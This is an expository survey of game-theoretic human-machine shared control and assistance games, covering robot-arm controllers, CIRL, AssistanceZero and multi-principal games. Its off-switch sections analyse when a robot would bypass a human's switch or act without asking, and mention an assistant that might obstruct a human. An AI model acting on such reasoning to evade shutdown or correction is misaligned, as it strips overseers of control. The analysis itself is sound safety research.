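Cooperative game theory also has rules for dividing a total. The best known is the Shapley value, which pays each player the average of what it adds to a group, taken over every order in which the players could join. Başar and colleagues explain that it is the only rule meeting four conditions: it hands out the whole total, treats identical contributors alike, gives nothing to a player who adds nothing, and stays consistent when two games are added together. If v(S) is the value that a group S can produce, then with two players the formula reduces to

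φ₁ = v({1}) + ½ [ v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) ]

Each player gets what it could produce alone plus half of the extra value from working together.

If the Nash costs in the cursor game are what each player gets alone, working together saves 0.102 by lowering the total cost to its minimum of 0.062. Each player should get half of that saving, or 0.051, which would make the machine's cost 0.020 − 0.051 = −0.031. Its actual cost at that minimum is +0.021, so the person would have to transfer about 0.053 units of cost reduction to the machine. The person can't do this because the cost is the height of a rectangle on a screen, which one player can't give to another.

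Companies that share a communications network can minimise their total cost and then use the Shapley value to divide it, because they can pay each other. A patient can't compensate an exoskeleton for its tracking error. When payoffs can't be transferred, α has to determine both the outcome and how the benefit is divided.

### A robot arm with two targets

Franceschi and colleagues turned the joint cost into a controller for a robot arm that a person moves by hand. Suppose that the two are carrying a large component. The robot has planned a path, but the person may want to change it to avoid an obstacle, while the robot may know about limits of its joints that the person can't see. Each therefore has its own target, z_h for the human and z_r for the robot, and the two costs are

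J_h = ∫ [ (z − z_h)ᵀ Q_hh (z − z_h) + (z − z_r)ᵀ Q_hr (z − z_r) + u_hᵀ R_h u_h ] dt

J_r = ∫ [ (z − z_h)ᵀ Q_rh (z − z_h) + (z − z_r)ᵀ Q_rr (z − z_r) + u_rᵀ R_r u_r ] dt

Here z is the position and velocity of the arm's tip, and u_h and u_r are the two players' forces. The Q matrices weight distance from each target, so Q_hr describes how much the human cares about the robot's target. The R matrices weight effort.

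In the weighted sum αJ_h + (1 − α)J_r, the squared distances from two targets combine into a squared distance from a single one, plus a constant that neither player can change. That single target is

z_ref = (Q_h + Q_r)⁻¹ (Q_h z_h + Q_r z_r)

with Q_h = αQ_hh + (1 − α)Q_rh and Q_r = αQ_hr + (1 − α)Q_rr. (The paper's main text swaps Q_hr and Q_rh in these two definitions. Its appendix has them right, and both matrices are zero in the simulations.) The agreed target is an average, so, like the compromise between Na and Cole's driver and controller, it may lead straight to an obstacle that lies between the two targets.

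In the simulations, the human's target was at 1 metre and the robot's at 0.5 metres. Both players weighted position error at 1, velocity at 0.0001 and effort at 0.0005. The controller made the arm behave like a mass of 10 kilograms with some damping and no spring. With these settings, the agreed position is α × 1 + (1 − α) × 0.5, which is 0.60 metres at α = 0.2, 0.75 at α = 0.5 and 0.95 at α = 0.9.

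The weight α also determines how the work is divided. The joint cost multiplies the human's effort by α and the robot's by 1 − α, so if the two individual costs weight effort equally, the robot supplies a fraction α of the total force. At α = 0.9 the shared target is close to the person's and the robot supplies 90% of the force, while at α = 0.2 the target is close to the robot's and the person supplies 80%.

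Franceschi and colleagues compared this controller with two others. In the independent version, each player plans as if the other's force were an outside disturbance. In the non-cooperative version, the players are at a Nash equilibrium, which the computer finds by solving coupled Riccati equations. Under both, the arm came to rest where the forces balanced, but each player kept pushing towards its own target. For the independent controller at α = 0.5, the formulas give a resting point of 0.75 metres, the same as the agreed target, but each side has to push with about 8 newtons to hold the arm there.

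Under the cooperative controller, both forces fell to zero. Once the arm reaches the agreed target, neither player has an error left to correct, and without a spring the arm stays where it is. (If the controller simulated a spring, somebody might have to keep pushing against it.)

Franceschi and colleagues also varied the robot's effort weight while holding α at 0.5. With the cooperative controller, the final position stayed the same and only the division of labour changed, because the target formula doesn't contain the effort weights. With the other two controllers, the final position moved. For the independent controller, cutting the robot's effort weight to a tenth shifts the calculated resting point from 0.75 to about 0.62 metres. This is a practical advantage of the cooperative form, since a designer can make the robot work harder without moving the final position towards the robot's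 own target.

Whether the human or the robot leads depends on their weights on position error as well as on α. When the robot's weight on position error was a tenth of the human's, the two targets counted about equally at α = 0.1, and at α = 0.5 the agreed position was already 0.95 metres.

### A trained operator

For the physical test, Franceschi and colleagues used a UR5, a common industrial arm, and an operator they had trained on all three controllers. The operator's target was at 0.6 metres and the robot's at 0.3 metres. A monitor showed both targets and the tip of the arm, but not the agreed target, which the operator had to work out from α. The robot had access to the operator's target, and the researchers had estimated the operator's cost function beforehand.

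The arm came to rest under all three controllers. The forces died away and the movement was smoother with the cooperative controller, whereas with the other two the robot kept pulling, which caused oscillations because the operator didn't behave exactly as modelled. Franceschi and colleagues also compared the operator's measured force with each model's prediction over 3.5 seconds, and the cooperative model fitted best.

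The cooperative fit shows that a person who has learned the agreement can keep to it, but not that people would adopt it unprompted, since the operator had been told α and taught how the robot would use it. The task may also explain part of the better fit. The cooperative model predicts almost no force after the arm arrives, so anyone who stops pushing at the right place will match it. The other models predict a particular steady force, which is harder to hold.

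Franceschi and colleagues conclude that the cooperative form suits tasks in which the human leads and the non-cooperative form those in which the robot leads. People welcome help towards their own target but probably won't work hard to help a robot reach its target, as the cooperative solution requires at low α. A non-cooperative robot doesn't rely on that help and pulls towards its target itself. The simulated threshold of α = 0.6, above which cooperation lowered the human's cost, may be too high, because in the other two controllers α also scales down the modelled human's weight on error, to a fifth of its full value at α = 0.2.

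### What a person gains by breaking the agreement

The main objection to these cooperative solutions is that the person hasn't agreed to follow them. In the cursor game, if the machine holds m at its Nash bargaining value of 0.096, the person's best response is h ≈ −0.101. This cuts the person's cost from 0.074 to 0.065 but raises the machine's from 0.0026 to 0.025, which is worse for the machine than having no agreement.

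The robot arm has the same problem. The robot's part of the joint solution works like a spring anchored at the agreed target, and a person can lean on a spring. Suppose that the robot keeps to its part while the person pushes however hard suits them best. With Franceschi and colleagues' simulation settings, the person's cost per second once the arm is at rest would be:

| α | Agreed target | Person's cost if they keep to it | Person's cost if they lean on the arm | Where the arm then rests |
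|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 m | 0.160 | 0.032 | 0.92 m |
| 0.5 | 0.75 m | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.875 m |
| 0.9 | 0.95 m | 0.0025 | 0.0023 | 0.955 m |

Breaking the agreement saves the person a fraction 1 − α of this cost. The saving is only 10% at α = 0.9, which gives them little reason to deviate, but 80% at α = 0.2, which gives them a strong one. This is a second reason to use the cooperative form only when the human leads, because when α is low the agreement requires the most from the person and they also gain the most by breaking it. In Braun and colleagues' experiments, pairs of people drifted towards Nash outcomes, which suggests that at least some people will find such gains by feel.

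One reply is that people use the same machine many times. Suppose that the machine keeps to the bargain in the cursor game until the person breaks it, and then plays the Nash equilibrium for good. If δ is the chance of another round, keeping the bargain pays when

0.074 ≤ 0.065 (1 − δ) + 0.144 δ

which requires a δ of only about 0.11. On paper, then, repetition is easily enough. But the person has to know that the threat exists, and the machine has to tell a breach from a clumsy movement. A designer may not want to carry out the threat either. A rehabilitation robot that gives a patient worse help for the rest of the course, because the patient once leaned on it, has failed at its job.

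### Showing what the machine intends

Another reply is that the machine can make its side of the agreement visible. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot that infers the user's goal and then moves in a way that reveals its guess. The user's share of control starts at a baseline, falls once the robot's confidence in the goal passes a threshold, and falls further as the robot nears that goal, down to a fixed minimum. A user who sees the robot heading for the wrong goal can therefore correct it while they still have most of the control, unless the robot is already confident in its wrong guess.

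Visibility helps a person who would keep an agreement if they understood it, like the operator of the UR5. It does not change the costs in the table above, and a person who can see exactly where the robot is going may find it easier to work out how hard to lean.

### Changing the weight during the task

The remaining way to handle an apparent breach of the agreement is to treat it as a request to renegotiate. In *Adaptive Impedance Controller for Human-Robot Arbitration based on Cooperative Differential Game Theory* (Franceschi, Pedrocchi and Beschi, 2022), the force between the person and the robot sets the bargaining solution. The controller uses this force as a sign of whether the person wants to lead or follow.

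The 2023 role-arbitration controller changes α for a different reason, lowering it when the arm is near an obstacle, the edge of its workspace, its final target, or a posture in which it can't move freely in every direction. Above α = 0.5, where the weighting favours the person, the robot uses the cooperative solution, which relies on the person's agreement. Below that, it switches to the non-cooperative solution and pulls towards its planned path.

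Franceschi and colleagues tested it on a UR5 with five people, one of whom had never used a robot. They compared it with manual guidance, in which the robot follows the person's hand, and with impedance control, in which a virtual spring pulls the arm towards the planned path.

| Situation | Manual guidance | Impedance control | Changing α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the robot knows about an obstacle | Collided | Almost always avoided it | Almost always avoided it |
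| Only the person knows about an obstacle | Avoided it, but two people triggered an emergency stop | Avoided it, but partly left the safe workspace | Avoided it and stayed within the workspace best |
| The person wants an extra stop on the way | Reached it accurately | Couldn't reach it properly | Reached it about as accurately as manual guidance |

The new controller was the only one that handled all three situations. In the first, it needed more force than manual guidance because the robot had to pull the person away from the obstacle. Franceschi and colleagues treat that force as a signal to the person that the robot is trying to lead.

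However, the experimenters had told participants that the robot might take control and had asked them to let it lead if they sensed this, so the agreement came, in effect, from the instructions. The study shows that people who have agreed to yield can recognise when to do so, but it did not test stubborn or distracted users.

Renegotiation also creates an incentive to exaggerate. This controller estimates the person's target from the direction and size of their push, so a harder push moves the estimate further. In the simulated arm with α = 0.5, a person whose target is 1 metre can push as if it were 1.5 metres. The agreed target is then 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 metre. People can do this without planning to, simply by pushing harder until the arm goes where they want.

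### Redesigning the machine instead

A designer can also drop the agreement and keep only the joint goal. Varga (2024), in *Toward Adaptive Cooperation*, describes shared control that is cooperative in purpose but formally a non-cooperative game. The designer writes a global cost J_g, which measures how well the whole system performs, and chooses the machine's own cost function to minimise it:

θ_a* = arg min J_g(θ_a), given that both players are at a Nash equilibrium

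Here θ_a stands for the weights in the machine's cost function. The calculation already assumes that the person may follow their own interest, so there is no agreement for them to break.

The problem is circular because the best weights for the machine depend on the person's cost function, which Varga expects to change once the machine changes. The proposed method repeats three steps while the system runs: estimate how each player reacts to the state, work out the cost functions that would explain those reactions, and compute new weights for the machine.

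Varga simulated a road-maintenance vehicle in which a person moves a mechanical arm and the automation steers. Halfway through a 120-second run, the simulated person's weight on the arm's error dropped from 50 to 0.5, as it might if the person were tired or working in fog. The adaptive version recomputed the machine's weights every second and took over more of the work. After the drop, its typical tracking error was about one-eleventh of the error when the machine's weights stayed fixed.

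Given the objection about enforcement, this is an improvement, but the evidence for it is thin. The simulated person optimised a cost function of exactly the form the method assumes. In a test with a real person using a joystick, tracking was closer with adaptation in the published part of the run, but Varga gives no error figures for it and leaves a study with many participants to future work. Varga also notes that further methods are needed to keep the system stable when it estimates the person's reactions badly.

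The person may also act strategically, because the machine puts in more effort when the person puts in less. This response is appropriate for a tired operator, but it also rewards one who is merely coasting, and it would be wrong for a patient who needs the exercise.

Hafs and colleagues also do without a binding agreement in their wrist exoskeleton. Leaving out the tracking error and two small terms that keep the calculation stable, the robot's cost is

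½ ∫ [ (1 − λ) u_rᵀ R̄ u_r + λ u_hᵀ R̄ u_h ] dt

where R̄ is a fixed matrix and λ is the adjustable parameter that shifts the emphasis from the robot's effort to the human's. Whereas α appears in a joint cost that the person must also adopt, λ appears only in the robot's cost function, so the designer can change it without asking the patient to agree to anything.

### Newer work on authority

Several recent designs vary authority in other ways, though mostly without testing whether a person would accept the arrangement. In *Non Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human-Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility* (2025), a person and a robot have to reach their destinations without getting in each other's way. At α = 0.05, the human goes straight to the destination with minimal effort and the robot makes a long detour. At α = 0.5, they share the effort more equally. A low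 α favours the human here, the opposite of Franceschi and colleagues' convention, so α values can't be interpreted without the formula. Both players follow the computed solution in this scenario, so neither tries to avoid the effort assigned to it.

*Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* gives both players the same running cost but doesn't assume that the human will act optimally. The robot compares the system's actual movement with the movement predicted by several candidate models of the person, assigns each model a probability, and chooses its next action using all the models, weighted by probability. In simulations, this led to a lower cost for the robot than responding only to the most likely model. The method handles a person who departs from the plan by mistake, but its candidate models don't include the different cost function of a person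 who wants something else.

Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Flip-Team*, return to the question of who should be in control at each moment, and add a chance element to the human's power to override. They prove that optimal switching rules exist in which neither player has to randomise. For linear-quadratic systems, a computer can calculate those rules without knowing the exact state of the vehicle or robot. The two players receive the same payoff, so neither gains by breaking the agreement. This assumes that the person and the machine already want the same thing, an assumption that Franceschi and colleagues' approach, with its two targets, doesn't need.

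## When only the human knows the goal: common-payoff games

A machine built to pursue exactly what a person wants still has to find out what that is, and people are often bad at writing their goals down. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed a game for this situation in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Both players receive the same payoff, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. Many researchers now call this an **assistance game**. The paper uses payoffs instead of costs, so the players try to maximise them.

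The original name comes from *inverse reinforcement learning*, a method that infers a person's goal by watching them act and assuming that they act as well as they can. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two problems with it. First, the robot might adopt the person's goal as its own, and try to get coffee for itself when its owner wants coffee. This is easy to fix by having the robot always aim at the owner's payoff. The second problem is harder to fix. The method assumes that the person behaves as if nobody were watching, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone how to make it.

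Formally, the game consists of:

- S, the possible states of the world, which both players can see
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to the human and the robot
- T, the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- Θ, the set of possible values of θ
- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the payoff that both players earn at each step
- P₀, the probabilities of the starting state and of θ, which both players know
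- γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later payoffs count for less

The game starts with a random draw of θ, which only the human sees. The players then act step by step, and each sees the other's actions.

Finding the best pair of policies for two players with private information is extremely hard in general. Here the only private information is θ, which makes the problem easier. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees only what both players can see and hands each of them a rule. The human's rule specifies an action for every possible θ. The coordinator faces a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, which is a problem with one decision-maker and a partly hidden state. The robot doesn't have to remember the whole history, because its current belief, a probability for each θ, contains everything it needs. After each human action it updates that belief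 by Bayes' rule:

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × probability that a human with goal θ would take this action

The last factor is a model of how the human behaves, so what the robot infers from an action depends on that model. The coordinator is also only a mathematical device. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow their half of the plan.

### Paperclips and staples

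A small example shows why the human should teach. A human and a robot make office supplies. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially believes that every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

A human who ignores the robot makes two of whichever item is worth more, and makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. Suppose the robot expects this. If it sees two staples, it concludes that θ lies between 0 and 0.5. Its best option is to act on the average, 0.25. At that value, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each.

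Now let the human take the robot's response into account. The total payoff is

- 92(1 − θ) for starting with two staples
- 1 + 50 = 51 for starting with one of each
- 92θ for starting with two paperclips

One of each beats two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), or θ > 41/92. It beats two paperclips when θ < 51/92. The human should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.446 and 0.554). At θ = 0.49, for example, making one of each instead of two staples lowers the value of the human's items from 1.02 to 1 but raises the value of the robot's items from 45.9 to 50.

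The robot's rule is still the best reply to this new behaviour, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. The human teaches without a request from the robot or a separate reward for teaching, because the robot's output affects the payoff they share.

Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the total payoff only from 69 to about 69.3, because it makes a difference only in the middle 11% of cases. The gain can be larger in richer tasks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a person steering a robot around a grid to show it which areas were valuable. An "expert" demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A teaching demonstration visited other valuable areas too. Over 500 randomly chosen goals, robots that had seen teaching demonstrations did significantly better. Because the people were simulated, the test shows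 that teaching would help, but not that real people teach this way.

### When efficient behaviour reveals nothing

The cursor game gives a more extreme case. Suppose that both players now want to minimise the person's cost, but the machine doesn't know the person's favourite value of m. It was 0.7 in the original game. With θ in its place, the cost is

c_H = ½(h − m/3 + 2/15)² + (8/45)(m − θ)²

While the machine holds m fixed, the best cursor position is m/3 − 2/15 for every θ, so observing a perfectly efficient person gives the machine no information about θ, however long it observes.

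Suppose θ is equally likely to be 0.7 or −0.7. A machine that has learned nothing about θ does best to leave m at 0, which gives a cost of 0.087 in every trial. But the person could use one trial to signal θ, by placing the cursor 0.1 to the right of its best position for 0.7 or 0.1 to the left for −0.7. This adds 0.005 to the cost of that trial and, if the machine interprets the signal correctly, reduces the cost of each later trial by 0.087.

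The machine can also make ordinary behaviour more revealing. If it copies the cursor, the person's best position becomes (4θ − 1)/9, which is 0.2 when θ = 0.7 and −0.42 when θ = −0.7. The machine can then calculate θ from the cursor, without needing a code from the person. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, studied this idea with mazes in which the machine unlocks doors for a person whose destination it doesn't know. The machine commits to a set of open doors before the person moves. Each set in effect makes a new maze, which can reveal something different about the destination. In their simulations, a machine that chose mazes to learn about the goal estimated it much better than one that only watched.

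If the machine misses the signal, the person may be unable to get what they want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with a robot that helps a person build a shape from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person places the third and the robot places the fourth. The person wants either both new blocks at the side, or one at the side and one on top.

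Suppose the person wants both at the side, but the robot gives that goal a probability of only 0.2. The person puts a block at the side. Someone with this goal would always do so, while someone with the other goal would do so half the time, since for them the order doesn't matter. The robot's belief in the correct goal rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × ½) = 1/3

That is still below one half, so the robot puts the last block on top. If the person puts their block on top, the robot becomes certain of the wrong goal and puts the last block at the side. Either way, they build the wrong shape. This happens whenever the robot's initial belief in the correct goal is below 1/3, even if the robot assumes people never make mistakes.

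Lazarski and Fernández Fisac address this problem with a robot that expects people to choose their actions partly for what they communicate. A person who wanted a block on top would put one there first, because that makes the goal clear, while starting at the side leaves some chance that the robot gets it wrong. If the person starts at the side, the robot therefore becomes certain that both blocks belong there, and it builds the right shape whatever it believed at the start.

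Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning is enough to solve the whole game if each goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce performance on the task. The calculation is then about as easy as if the robot already knew the goal. Neither of the earlier examples meets the second condition, because making one of each and moving the cursor off its best position both sacrifice a little value. The method also depends on people choosing their actions this way, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac didn't test the method with people.

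### The off-switch game

The most direct way to correct a machine is to switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent that, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether making the machine uncertain about the goal would remove that reason.

The robot is considering an action, and only the human knows what the action is worth. The robot can act without giving the human a chance to intervene, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or defer. If it defers, the human sees what it plans to do and either allows the action or switches the robot off.

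Suppose the action is worth +4 with probability 0.75 and −8 with probability 0.25. Acting at once is worth

0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 8 = 1

A human who never errs allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.75 × 4 = 3. The robot does best to leave the switch alone. It defers because the human knows whether the action is good, and being switched off is evidence that the action was bad, not because it is built to obey or gets a bonus for obeying.

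Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, whatever the robot believes, deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

People do make mistakes, though. Suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

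0.75 × 4 × (1 − e) − 0.25 × 8 × e = 3 − 5e

This is more than 1 only while e is below 0.4. Above 0.4, a robot that cares only about the human's payoff should bypass the switch. At e = 0.5, the human's choice is no better than a coin toss, and deferring is worth 0.5, halfway between acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an automated car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

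The value of deferring also depends on which kind of mistake the human makes. If the human wrongly stops good actions with probability e₁ and wrongly allows bad ones with probability e₂, deferring is worth 3 − 3e₁ − 2e₂. A human who approves everything has e₁ = 0 and e₂ = 1, so deferring is worth the same as acting.

How much error the robot should tolerate also depends on how confident it is:

| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect human | Deferring is best while e is below |
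|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −2 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 3 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 3.88 | 3.96 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | never strictly best |

(In the first row, the best alternative to deferring is switching off.) A robot that is 99% sure should defer only to someone who is wrong less than 2% of the time. An overconfident robot is therefore hard to correct, even if it has exactly the same goal as the human.

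Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise against simply making the robot very uncertain. In their simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified was more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss in usefulness grew with the number of actions it had to choose from.

The case for deference depends on the robot's model of the human, which can be wrong. If people err 10% of the time, deferring is worth 2.5, but a robot that puts their error rate at 50% will act at once and get 1. The opposite mistake loses less here, since deferring to someone who errs half the time gives 0.5 instead of 1, and it leaves the human in charge of the switch. A single error rate e is also a crude model, because people are presumably less likely to get an important decision wrong than a trivial one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and patterns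 of human error, and proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, tried several forms of bounded rationality and again found that uncertainty about the human's payoff is necessary for deference. The toddler example shows that this uncertainty isn't sufficient.

### When the human and the machine see different things

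In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that even a perfectly rational human may not be worth consulting every time.

Their example is an assistant that deletes files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which. The assistant has obtained some code that is written for one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

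| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

Not running it gives 0. If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1.0 faces an even chance of +3 or −5, so they refuse. A user with version 2.0 faces an even chance of −1 or +5, so they agree. The average payoff across the two versions is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

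The user and the assistant do better if the assistant runs version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about version 2.0 code. The average payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well. The assistant sometimes takes the decision away from a user who makes no mistakes and shares its payoff, because the user would otherwise reject code that works.

If the assistant can say which code it has, the user can make every decision correctly, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the assistant can always defer. Garber and colleagues prove that this works in general if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. Giving the human more information, or letting the assistant send a limited message, never lowers the best policies' payoff, but either change can make the assistant defer less often. A designer who wants people to keep control therefore can't assume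 that a slightly better display will help, and has to work out the new equilibrium.

### Why these games were too hard to solve

All of these examples have a handful of goals and one or two moves. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero* that researchers had largely dismissed assistance games for more complicated problems. Earlier studies used fewer than 20 possible goals.

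Planning is difficult because the robot has to choose actions that are good on average over every goal the human might still have, while also considering how each action will change what it learns later. The number of possible beliefs and futures quickly becomes unmanageable. The quality of the solution also depends on how accurate the model of the human is, and real people don't behave like the optimal planners that most earlier work assumed.

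Laidlaw and colleagues addressed both with a task based on the block-building computer game Minecraft. A person builds a house while an assistant, who hasn't seen the plan, tries to help. The space is 11 × 10 × 10 blocks with ten types of block (counting air), which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Each correct change to a block adds 1 to the shared payoff, and each incorrect change subtracts 1. Some help, such as digging out the foundation, requires little knowledge of the plan, while adding decorations requires a lot.

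Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard trial-and-error learning method, but it barely worked. Early in training, the assistant's guesses were usually wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but they warn that this changes the game. Such an assistant might gain by stopping the human from placing blocks so that it can place them itself.

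AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. That kind of search needs to know what each move leads to and how good the result is, and here both depend on the hidden plan. So AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict which type of block belongs in each place and what the human will do next, and uses the predictions in its search. Tested with a simulated human on houses that were not in the training data, it did much better:

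| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The simulated human in this test imitated real players. To see how much the choice of human model mattered, Laidlaw and colleagues built eight models and trained an assistant with each. Two planned well but used no data from real players. They built houses much faster than people do, predicted people's actions badly, and produced the worst assistants. Models that only imitated recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly. The best assistants came from models that combined imitation with planning. The recordings came from only five people, so a useful model doesn't necessarily need much data.

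### Sixteen builders

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant with 16 people. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then under four conditions in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate such a helper. Developers use the same kind of imitation training as a first step in turning a language model into a chatbot. The participants didn't know which assistant they had.

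Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. Several were impressed by how it responded to corrections. When it built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. Nobody had programmed this behaviour. When the assistant is unsure of the goal and the person knows the goal, a broken block is strong evidence about the neighbouring blocks.

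This is the best evidence so far that assistance games can work with real people on a task of some size. But the study was small, and the test for fewer actions was one-sided. Participants could also see the plan of the house on their screens, so they always knew exactly what they wanted, as the theory assumes. Someone designing their own house might change their mind halfway through. The study also didn't include an assistant trained on people's ratings, the usual next step for chatbots, because that method doesn't transfer easily to a task in which two players act at once.

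### Successors in 2026

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how close to optimal a practical method can get when the game is repeated and the goal may change every round. The human sees the goal and acts, the assistant sees only the action and responds, and both learn from the shared payoff. Even a small game with ten goals and five actions for each player has 5¹⁰ × 5⁵, or about 30 billion, possible policy pairs.

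They give the first provably efficient learning methods for this game. Over many rounds, the players' average payoff reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage, unless a standard assumption about hard computing problems is false. The 63% is a worst-case guarantee, and players should do better in many games. A bigger limitation for designers is that the human has to follow a learning algorithm too. That algorithm rarely changes the human's policy, so that the assistant has time to adapt, but real people may change theirs more often.

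Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) apply assistance games to conversation in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Their assistant receives an ambiguous request and must either ask a question or act. Their method, REVOIR, uses a language model to list what the user might mean and weight each possibility. It then simulates the user's answers and estimates how much each would improve the assistant's next action. The assistant asks only if the improvement is worth the user's time.

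With the payoffs from the off-switch game, if the user always answers correctly and a question lowers the payoff by k, asking is worth 3 − k and acting at once is worth 1, so the assistant should ask whenever k is less than 2. If the user can also undo a bad action completely, and undoing it lowers the payoff by c, acting first is worth 3 − 0.25c, because only a quarter of actions need undoing. Acting first is then better than asking whenever c is less than 4k.

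In tests on planning household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as a system trained specifically to ask them, which satisfied 44%. REVOIR often skipped a question when users could easily correct an answer. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt in this way, and they asked fewer questions the longer they reasoned.

The users in these tests were language models playing a role. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made the test harder by giving the assistant a model of the user that differed from the one it faced, but neither was a person. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such simulated users. When developers trained assistants with language models that had only been told to act as users, switching to larger models brought no significant improvement,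 but larger models did help if they had first been trained as user simulators. The study suggests that this is because a larger model writes more fluently without behaving more like a real user. This fits what Laidlaw and colleagues found in Minecraft, where the most capable simulated builders produced the worst assistants.

### Several people with different goals

A single human has no reason to mislead the machine, because both receive the same payoff. This changes when a machine serves several people. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study a robot that tries to maximise the total payoff of everyone it serves, while each person cares only about their own.

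Take two flatmates, Ana and Ben, who share a robot that can clean one room a day. They value the rooms as follows:

| | Room A | Room B | Room C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

If both are honest, the robot cleans room B. But if Ana acts as if only room A mattered to her, the totals become 1 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.55 for C, so the robot cleans A and Ana gets 0.6 instead of 0.4. Ben can do the same with room C. If both exaggerate, A and C tie at 1, and a robot that picks between them at random gives Ana 0.3 and Ben 0.275 on average, which is worse for both than room B. Whatever the other does, each gains by exaggerating, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, even though the robot's goal is to help them both.

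A cleverer robot can't fully solve the problem. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem about voting that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. Suppose people care far more about what the robot does later than about the demonstrations. Then any procedure the robot uses that involves no chance and gives everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do must either choose between only two outcomes or let one person decide. In a simulation with two people, an honest demonstration was best for one person when the other's goal overlapped with theirs, but a misleading one was better when it didn't.

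Demonstrations can make a person give up some payoff for certain kinds of dishonesty. Suppose the robot learns by letting the flatmates choose a room for a while, and Ben realises that it will settle on room A unless he appears to prefer B. Each time he chooses B instead of C, he loses 0.10. Each time the robot later cleans B instead of A, he gains 0.45. Lying leaves him worse off overall only if he has to demonstrate more than 4.5 times for every time the robot acts alone.

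Fickinger and colleagues show that this loss reduces the number of situations in which people gain by lying, and they use it to design a procedure that encourages people to reveal all their preferences. But while the flatmates are choosing, each picks their own favourite and the robot isn't yet serving them both, so a longer demonstration period encourages honesty but leads to worse rooms. It also doesn't stop Ana from exaggerating, because she does so by choosing the room she really likes best.

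## Giving the human player a bounded model

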